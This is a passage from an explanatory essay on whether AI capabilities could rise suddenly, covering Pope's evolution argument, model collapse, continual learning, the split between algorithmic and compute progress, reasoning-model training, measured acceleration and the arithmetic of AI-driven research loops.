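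The table also shows why the human case was so different. A brain in one generation does about as much learning as a brain in the next, so *r* is close to 1, and after 5,000 generations, past generations have done thousands of times as much learning as the current one. The ratio of past to current learning is lower for AI because its compute keeps growing, not because its developers waste less. If growth slowed to 20% a generation, the discarded compute would be five times what the newest model used. Reuse would then be worth much more, though slower growth would also make the gains from each new generation smaller.

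The sum leaves out experiments. For GPT-4, Pope guessed that all of OpenAI's tuning runs together used less compute than the final training run, citing OpenAI's statement that it predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The guess could easily be wrong for other models. But even if experiments took nine times as much compute as the final run, reusing all of it would give a tenfold gain, equal to less than a generation and a half of progress if compute grows fivefold per generation. That jump would be noticeable, but far smaller than the factor of a billion that Pope attributes to evolution.

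Counting compute also makes reuse look more valuable than it is, because old and new models were trained on largely the same text. Adding up the training compute of ten companies' models would give a big total, but most of that compute would have gone into learning the same things ten times. So I think Pope is right about training compute, at least while compute keeps growing quickly.

### What about everything a chatbot forgets?

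Kulveit's complaint that GPT-4 forgets between chats is about the second loss. Pope's calculation leaves this loss out, and models now do an enormous amount of work after training.

Google publishes the best series of figures. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said that Google's products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, roughly 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. At the May 2026 rate, they process 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set, in under three and a half hours.

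A narrower count covers only the interfaces that let other companies' software use Google's models. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put direct use by customers at more than 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave about 22 billion in July, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gave nearly 32 billion in October. At the October rate, this traffic alone would match the size of Llama 3's training set in about eight hours.

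Llama 3 is a 2024 model from a company other than Google, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Newer training sets may well be several times larger. But even a set of 100 trillion tokens would be only 1/32 of what Google's products processed each month by May 2026.

These figures overstate how much learning AI loses, partly because models process the same text over and over. Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) adds 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads everything so far before taking the next. After 50 steps it has processed about 1.28 million tokens, but only 50,000 of them are different. Thousands of people also ask for the same recipe or line of code.

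Much of the rest is the model's own writing, which may teach it nothing. New information comes from outside the model, such as from a user's correction, a measurement, or a program that crashes. Even then, someone has to separate the good lessons from the bad ones. A small, cheap model may also have handled much of the traffic, so the tokens counted don't necessarily represent serious work.

If the fraction of Google's traffic worth keeping were 1 in 10,000, as Pope assumed for human culture, a year of traffic at the May 2026 rate would yield about 3.8 trillion tokens, a quarter of Llama 3's training set. If it were 1 in 100, a year would yield more than 25 times that training set. I know of no good measurement of the real fraction, and these two values lead to very different forecasts.

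Companies already keep some of what their models learn for use in later ones. Pichai said that Google's own developers were putting more than three trillion tokens a day through its AI coding tools, up from half a trillion in March, and that this "created a powerful feedback loop" for improving Gemini 3.5. He didn't say how much the feedback loop improved the model. Business customers often don't allow an AI company to train on their data, so it may learn much less from the people who use its models for the hardest work.

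### Do artificial learners benefit from having generations?

If the end of the reset caused the human rise, artificial learners that inherit from one another should outdo learners that don't. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* with small reinforcement-learning agents on three tasks. In the first, the agent guessed a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each right guess and losing one for each wrong guess. In the second, it had to visit goals in the right order on a 49-square grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of it. In the third, it had to find a short route through a set of cities without being told every city's location.

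In one version of the experiment, each generation started from random weights, as new AI models often do. At first, a new agent could always see its predecessor acting in the same environment, then less and less often, and by the end not at all. Training did not directly reward imitation, so the agent learned to copy its predecessor only if copying improved its score.

On the digit task, agents with one generation of inheritance did better than a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. On the city task, agents needed two generations to beat the single agent, and later generations added little.

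This result doesn't quite support the idea that keeping knowledge is what matters, because the long-lived agent never lost any. Cook and colleagues think that agent settled too early on habits from the start of its training, while a new agent could copy what worked without inheriting those habits. Scores improved when they partially restarted learners by resetting the last two layers of the network, and combining resets with inheritance worked better than either alone. Starting again from random weights may therefore have benefits as well as drawbacks, which is another reason to expect less from perfect reuse.

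In the other version, the agents' weights stayed fixed during the test, and they learned only through a working memory that changed as they acted. Cook and colleagues had first trained them alongside a demonstrator that could see everything but made mistakes. In the test, the best agent of each generation became the demonstrator for the next. Skill still built up across generations, and on the digit task it surpassed the original demonstrator's.

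The demonstrator had to be fairly good but not too good. Agents trained with a very accurate one relied on copying and explored too little to improve on what they saw, while agents trained with a very poor one never learned to copy. Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation of early humans also needed a balance between learning alone and learning from others, though for different reasons.

The experiment took place in tiny worlds with exact scores, and a program picked the best agent of each generation to teach the next. It shows that artificial learners can accumulate skill this way, but it is weak evidence of how much a language model would gain.

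### What happens when models learn from models?

Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when each language model learns mainly from text written by the previous one. They fine-tuned a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and so on. Later models still learned something of the task but made more errors. By the fifth generation, the continuation of a passage about medieval church towers was about translation into more than 100 languages.

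Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" for the loss of information that occurs when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Rare information disappears first. If 1 in 1,000 sentences mentions some fact and a model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. A model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact, and neither can its successors. In a second set of runs, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly.

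In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small language models from scratch, starting with simple children's stories. They either replaced the training data with each model's output or added the output to the existing data, which still included the original stories. Error rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference, since models trained on equally large sets of purely model-generated text still got worse, though more slowly.

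They also worked out the error for a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, every generation adds the same amount of error. If all the earlier data is kept, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² times as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds 1.64 times the first model's error.

| Generations | Latest output only | Latest output only, in ever larger amounts | All data kept |
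|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.63 |

Keeping all the data didn't always stop the error from growing. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces this way, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses vanished from the generated faces.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote their "original" stories. Returning to a fixed source protected the later models, and that source didn't have to be written by humans. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on artificial data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source, but it will collapse if unstable sources feed into it, even through other models.

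Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of artificial data can cause collapse, that larger models tend to suffer more, and that recovery is nearly impossible. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists when real and artificial data are mixed. By contrast, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The same paper also constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

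Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted this as collapse because the error had risen at all, while others said the model hadn't collapsed because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think the worst predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data after every round, which developers have no reason to do. However, they take the loss of rare material seriously.

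Repeated copying can even make what is learned more regular. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that generations of simple networks trained on each other's output can settle on a language with regular structure. Invented languages also become more regular in laboratory experiments where people learn them from one another in a chain. The networks are far simpler than a language model, so the result only hints at what might happen when language models learn from earlier ones.

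Archives matter to the overhang question because they prevent losses. Prehistoric people had no archive, so they lost any skill that nobody practised for a generation, whereas an AI developer can go back to the original text at any time. Retention in AI is therefore already high for anything written down and saved, which leaves less room for a sudden improvement.

### Can a model keep learning after its release?

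Continual learning means updating a model from experience as it works, without erasing its older skills. This is difficult because a network stores many skills in the same weights. Training on new material changes those weights to improve performance on that material, and can erase older skills because nothing in the process protects them. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, as Shumailov and colleagues did with 10% of the original data. This works fairly well but requires training on old material again. Another remedy is to change only a small part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact activated unusually strongly. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts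 cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%. A popular method that trains a small add-on to the network cut it by 71%, and updating only the selected memory slots cut it by 11%. The model learned about the same amount of new information with all three methods.

A model can also help write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write notes on what followed from it, and then train on the notes. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers later. The model then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

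The memory features in commercial chatbots mostly avoid this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024 and let it draw on a user's past conversations in 2025. Such a system saves text and adds whatever seems relevant to the context window of a new conversation. It can keep details of a user's job, preferences and unfinished projects, but it doesn't make the model better at a subject such as chemistry, and what one user teaches it isn't available to others.

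Kulveit's example is therefore out of date as a description of chatbots, though the point still holds for their weights. It is less clear how much the weights matter. The agents in Cook and colleagues' experiment built up skill over generations even though their weights were fixed. People don't inherit their parents' brain connections either, but they pass on a lot of knowledge through books. A company's agents could keep a shared manual, correct it as they work, and read the relevant pages before each job. But a model would have to find the right page and understand it, and it couldn't learn a skill that nobody has put into words, much as a person can't learn to play the violin just by reading about it.

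### Would solving it cause a sudden gain?

The best reason to expect a sudden capability gain is that copies of a model could pool what they learn. A human expert has to teach each pupil separately, which takes years. If a million copies of a model each worked for an hour and combined their lessons, every copy would gain up to 114 years of experience in that hour. People have never been able to do this, so we can't use human history to estimate how well it would work.

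Forgetting could also hide how close a method is to being useful. Suppose a developer updates a model every day, and each update erases 1% of its older skills. After a year the model would have about 3% of them left, and nobody would use it. If each update erased 0.1%, it would keep 69%, and at 0.01% it would keep 96%. Steady technical progress would thus turn a useless system into a good one in two steps, each cutting the forgetting rate tenfold.

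But developers could begin with monthly updates instead of daily ones. If each update lost 1% of the model's older skills, the model would still have 89% of them after a year. Developers could repair the damage with old training examples and gradually shorten the interval as the methods improved. They already do something similar when they release a new version every few months.

Pooling what a million copies learn would also be harder than the sum suggests. The copies would spend much of their time learning the same things, and some of their lessons would conflict. A mistake one copy learned could spread to all of them the same day, so a sensible company would test each update before using it, which would take time.

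How much a company gains from shortening the wait depends on how much there is to learn. Suppose a year's experience, absorbed all at once at the end of the year, would multiply some measure of a model's ability by some factor. If the model instead absorbs its experience daily, and a more able model learns proportionally more each day, the gains compound like interest.

| Ability after a year, with one update at the end | Ability after a year, with daily updates |
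|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 1.051 times |
| 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 times | about 7,300 times |

I think the last figure is far too high to take literally, because easy lessons run out, but the pattern is still useful. If a model learns only a little from use each year, continual learning would be a convenience, but if it learns a lot, the same method could bring a very large gain that Pope's calculation about training compute would not have predicted.

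Pope's argument is consistent with this. He says the human case gives no reason to expect sudden jumps in generality "without corresponding extensions of the training data". Records of models doing every kind of paid work, with the results attached, would be such an extension. He expects new ways for AI to gather its own data to bring a smaller relative jump than culture brought to humans, and the high retention that AI already has supports this view. A developer could estimate the remaining gain now by training two otherwise identical models, one with a month of such records and one without, and comparing them on work that neither has seen.

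## Have AI's large gains come from new training methods or from more computing power?

Training two models that differ in one respect is also the cleanest way to find out what caused a past gain. Researchers can keep the compute fixed and change the method, or keep the method and change the compute. The trouble is that the answer may depend on which change they make first. Suppose models score as follows on some test:

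| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 | 30 |
| New method | 22 | 50 |

A developer who changes both the training method and the amount of compute gains 30 points. If the method changes first, it adds 2 points and the compute then adds 28. In the reverse order, the compute adds 10 and the method adds 20. Of the 30 points, 18 appear only when both have changed, so they can't be credited to either change alone.

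Researchers usually measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the compute, the gain is tenfold. To estimate progress across the whole field, they often take the total improvement in models, subtract what the extra compute should have contributed, and credit the rest to methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress from growth that other inputs don't explain. This approach usually assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. The paper also considers the opposite extreme, in which a better method helps only if developers have enough compute to exploit it.

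### Methods that pay off at scale

One well-known study estimated that better methods cut the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of that reduction.

In one study, researchers trained small language models, swapped out modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute a model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so some of the improvements must overlap.

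The researchers then compared designs at different sizes. The leading design before 2017 was the LSTM, which processes a text in order and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced it, can directly access every earlier word. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amounts of compute developers were using in 2023.

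| Change in method | Estimated gain at 2023's compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a mistake developers made by following an early rule of thumb, which was to put too much of their extra compute into bigger models and too little into more text. This mistake also mattered more as models grew. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, these two changes account for 88% of the total.

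The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM was only about 77-fold at the amounts of compute in use in 2017. Much of the apparent steady progress in methods since then may therefore come from developers giving one invention more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the comparison. The efficiency of recent Transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant two times that of a plainer Transformer.

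The largest models in the experiment had 29 million adjustable weights, and the researchers extrapolated the LSTM results to roughly 100,000 times as much compute as they had tested. They also note that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers raised or lowered the assumed difference in scaling by 25%, but the multipliers themselves could be quite inaccurate.

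If they are roughly right, a developer could overlook an important method because it does little for a small model, or might even harm it. Similarly, the learner who never forgets is behind a faster but forgetful learner in the early years.

### How much of the yearly progress comes from methods?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from released models instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

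capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the method. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe but differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer content with last year's capability could have reached it with about a sixth of the compute:

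e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so methods supplied a little over half of that. Growth in compute can explain nearly all of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that notable models' training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, which adds another 0.24 units a year when *k* is 0.168.

The split between methods and computing power is very uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold yearly gain from methods, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or from a fifth to nine-tenths of all progress. Their equation also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, which they say they didn't have enough data to test.

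Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of yearly efficiency gains, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote it, guesses tenfold once reasoning training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He is suspicious of this guess because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, in December 2024, don't look different enough for DeepSeek-V3 to be about a million times as efficient, as tenfold yearly gains would imply.

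### Better data

Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gap. Developers used to train on text taken almost unedited from the web. Now they filter it heavily and add a lot of material generated by other models. Choosing what a model learns from is part of the learning process, although most estimates count it under "algorithms".

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer training text with those from newer model recipes. They took a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Making both changes was equivalent to using about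 15 times as much compute (1.57 times per year), less than the 44 times you get by multiplying the separate gains.

Results from small models may overstate the value of clean text, because small models have little room for anything useless. Patel and Han expect larger models to cope better with low-quality text. They also warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. They think its main achievement was to stop very large training runs from breaking down, which let developers use more compute. A calculation like the one by Ho and colleagues would attribute the resulting gains to compute, although developers couldn't have had them without the design work.

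None of this covers the biggest recent change in training, which is using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before they answer.

### One base model, before and after

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides an unusually clear comparison. It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek turned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, into a reasoning model.

The first version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. A program rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. During training, its success rate on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

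R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples and then used reinforcement learning. Next, it had the model write many answers, kept the best, and trained on these together with other material. The combined set had about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

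Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, scores 133.1, and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base and released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The best models without reasoning training had been gaining about 6 points a year, so R1's 6.6-point lead equals slightly more than a year of progress at that rate.

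R1 and V3 share the same base model, so its size and pretraining can't explain that difference. But R1 writes far more before it answers, so it uses more compute on each question. An updated V3, which still answered without long reasoning, reached 137.1 in March 2025. By then DeepSeek could apply what it had learned from R1, so the update doesn't show that ordinary training would have closed the gap.

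### Did the training add an ability or bring one out?

Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model already produces at least occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it therefore makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones.

Researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models, but with a large number of attempts, the base models solved more problems. An invented example with 100 problems shows how both can be true. Before training, the model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 easier problems, a 2% chance on each of 30 harder ones, and no chance on the last 10. Training raises the chance to 90% on the easier problems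 and to 50% on ten of the harder ones, but lowers it to zero on the other twenty. With one attempt per problem, the model now solves about 59 problems on average instead of 19, but with enough attempts it solves only 70 instead of 90.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 59% |
| 4 | 48% | 69% |
| 16 | 68% | 70% |
| 256 | 90% | 70% |

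The last row shows that the range of problems the model can solve has shrunk, although a developer who looked only at the first row would think it had learned to solve many new ones. Yue and colleagues report that this narrowing often gets worse as training goes on. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. With distillation, by contrast, a model could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one.

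One weakness of the test is that a model can succeed by a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Code that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to get right by luck.

Succeeding once in 256 attempts is often useless without a program that can pick out the successful attempt. Low reliability also makes long tasks likely to fail because errors build up, which is why people have to copy accurately to pass on a skill with many steps. Reinforcement learning might therefore make a practically impossible task routine even if it adds nothing to what the model can do in a single step.

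Others dispute the finding itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if the problems follow a planned order, or curriculum. This is plausible, because a model that has become reliable on one level of problem will start to have occasional successes on the next, which training can then reward. Yue and colleagues allow for this possibility, since they present their result as a limit on the methods of the time. They found that six popular training methods performed about equally well and fell far short of using everything the base model could do.

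Whether reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already had or adds new ones may not matter much for explaining a sudden gain. If the abilities were already there, pretraining built them up before anyone could use them, and a change in training that took little compute then made some of them usable. Pope describes the human leap in a similar way, as culture putting wasted learning to use. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the gain isn't limited to what the base model had already learned.

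### Did progress speed up?

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. If their training method mattered a great deal, measured AI progress should have sped up at about that time.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after, but says that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

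Another measure is the time horizon, used by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it is about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

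These numbers depend heavily on the tasks. When METR revised its set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. That shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more. In March 2026 it corrected its analysis, which cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about a third of one doubling, so it hardly affects the trend. METR also says that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

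Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, the most accurate fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact shape of the trend remains uncertain.

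The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five chances to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The other three measures draw largely on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may be much smaller in other kinds of work. But the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

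The new method could account for the faster gains even though their estimated start, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning models. The way researchers fit the trend lines could make that date too early. By Epoch AI's figures, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, about 5 points above where a trend of 6 points a year would have put the record. Reasoning models then gained 14 points a year. If the two lines have to meet, the steeper one has to start well before the September jump. With these numbers, they cross in January 2024.

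But models without reasoning training also began improving faster. In the same table, the best score among them rose 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then another 10 points by February 2025. Progress in the first year may look slower than it was, because the starting point, GPT-4, was a big step forward and its score has a wide margin of error. Still, something besides reasoning training probably helped in 2024, and better data is a reasonable guess.

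Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Their result is therefore poor evidence on its own, though it agrees with the others.

In AI Impacts' terms, this is mainly a change of rate. O1-mini arrived roughly ten months ahead of the earlier trend. By June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, the record was about three and a half years ahead of that trend. This lead is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the threshold suits technologies that improve much more slowly.

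### When steady progress looks sudden

A test can also make steady progress look abrupt. In Ho and colleagues' model, a score follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while the test is far too hard, climbs quickly when the AI's capability is close to the test's difficulty, and levels off near 100%. If capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year and all the questions on a test are about equally hard, scores in four successive years might be 1%, 16%, 84% and 99%. Someone who followed only that test would see the rise from 16% to 84% as a breakthrough.

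Researchers debated this at length before reasoning models existed. In 2022, Jason Wei and his co-authors described "emergent" abilities, such as some kinds of arithmetic, that small language models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly had. If these jumps were real and unpredictable, they would support the raw capacity explanation, because developers had mostly just made the models bigger.

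Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring produced the jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time produces a correct ten-digit answer only 3% of the time, but at 95% per digit it succeeds 60% of the time. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size.

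The argument continued in 2024, when Zhengxiao Du and others reported that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining error fell below a certain point, even under smoother scoring. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right choice, since a customer has no use for an invoice with one wrong digit.

A combined index avoids the flattening of scores near the bottom and top of any single test, but its units are still partly a choice. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A different scale could make the acceleration look larger or smaller. METR's measure has more natural units, but anyone plotting it still has to choose between hours and doublings. The comparison between V3 and R1 is safer because no reasonable scale would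 reverse the order of two models built on the same base.

### A new use for compute

GPT-5 is an example of a large gain without more training compute. It scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had so far spent little on reasoning training, so expanding it on a smaller model brought more benefit than a bigger round of pretraining. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow again with the next generation.

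So raw capacity, meaning training compute, can't have produced that gain. But reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which partly offsets the saving in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made models substantially more expensive to run.

Earlier growth in capacity also affected when the new method would work. Beren Millidge says in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning on language models took off partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward without help. GPT-2 would probably have gained very little from DeepSeek's procedure. Millidge attributes much of the models' earlier improvement to data, but they were also trained with more compute.

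Once the method worked, developers could expand it much faster than their total compute was growing. For example, if reinforcement learning started with 0.1% of a company's training compute and grew tenfold every six months while the total doubled, its share would reach 2.5% after a year.

| Months | Share of compute used for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 2.5% |
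| 18 | 12.5% |
| 24 | 62.5% |

After two years, the compute used for the new method can grow barely faster than the company's total compute. The overhang was compute that the company already had or would have bought anyway, and the new method used up most of it in a few steps.

Several forecasters have expected progress to slow for this reason. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) said progress might slow once reinforcement learning had caught up with the available compute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, forecast the slowdown for 2026 or 2027.

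Epoch AI's index showed no sign of a slowdown by the middle of 2026. Its top score rose 12.5 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow. Developers may also have found better problems to train models on, or better ways for models to learn from them, in which case the faster pace could outlast the overhang.

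## Could AI systems that do AI research cause a sudden gain?

Until recently, people did almost all the work of finding better training methods and better data. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement could help produce the next. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the comparison with human evolution but accepts two ways that AI capabilities might still increase quickly.

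One possible route to a sudden gain is for AI systems to do research on AI. Pope expects progress to speed up sharply around the time they contribute more to that research than people do. The other route is for AI systems to gather their own training data, for instance by running fast cycles of biology experiments.

### Is this what culture did for humans?

Pope expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans. On his account, culture replaced genetic evolution with a process several orders of magnitude faster. AI already improves at the speed of human research, and he doesn't think either route would suddenly replace human research with a process that much faster. He also thinks a system can refine its existing data only so far before it has to run experiments.

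Experiments can severely limit the second route. Suppose a biologist spends four weeks growing cells and one week analysing them. An AI that did the analysis instantly would cut the cycle from five weeks to four, a speedup of only 25%. To do much better, it would have to run more experiments at once or choose more informative ones.

Mowshowitz replied that both routes, AI systems improving AI training and AI systems collecting data, are what culture was for humans. He compared the first to people working out how to train other people, and the second to people preparing lessons for their children. He thought that an AI able to do a human researcher's job, at an AI's speed and in many copies, would speed up development by orders of magnitude. Even if AI took over one research role at a time, he expected the whole process to take years at most.

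Mowshowitz's comparison seems fair, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be. Pope argues that culture made such a difference because animals had been losing nearly everything they learned. AI researchers already keep their results in papers and code, so most of the gain would have to come from producing new results faster.

That could still be a lot faster. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with an AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. But a million researchers won't necessarily discover a million times as much, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

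### When does the loop speed up?

Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. Let *r* be the number of times it doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling their software efficiency doubles the research they do each month.

Suppose the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. The second requires twice as much new work, but the systems now work 2^*r* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

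| *r* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Efficiency after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 64 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 2.8 times |

If *r* stayed at 2, each round would take half as long as the one before, as in Christiano's forecast. That couldn't continue forever, so *r* would have to fall at some point. If *r* were 0.5, progress would never stop but would keep slowing down.

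It would be hard to tell early on whether *r* was above or below 1. The first three rounds take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months if *r* is 1.2, and 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months if it is 0.8. Random variation in how long discoveries take could easily hide that difference for a couple of years.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors drop the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research. They multiply three quantities:

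- how much efficiency improves for a given increase in research (the same *r*)
- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency improves
- how much more research gets done when AI is more capable

Progress speeds up by itself, with no extra chips or staff, only if the product is above 1.

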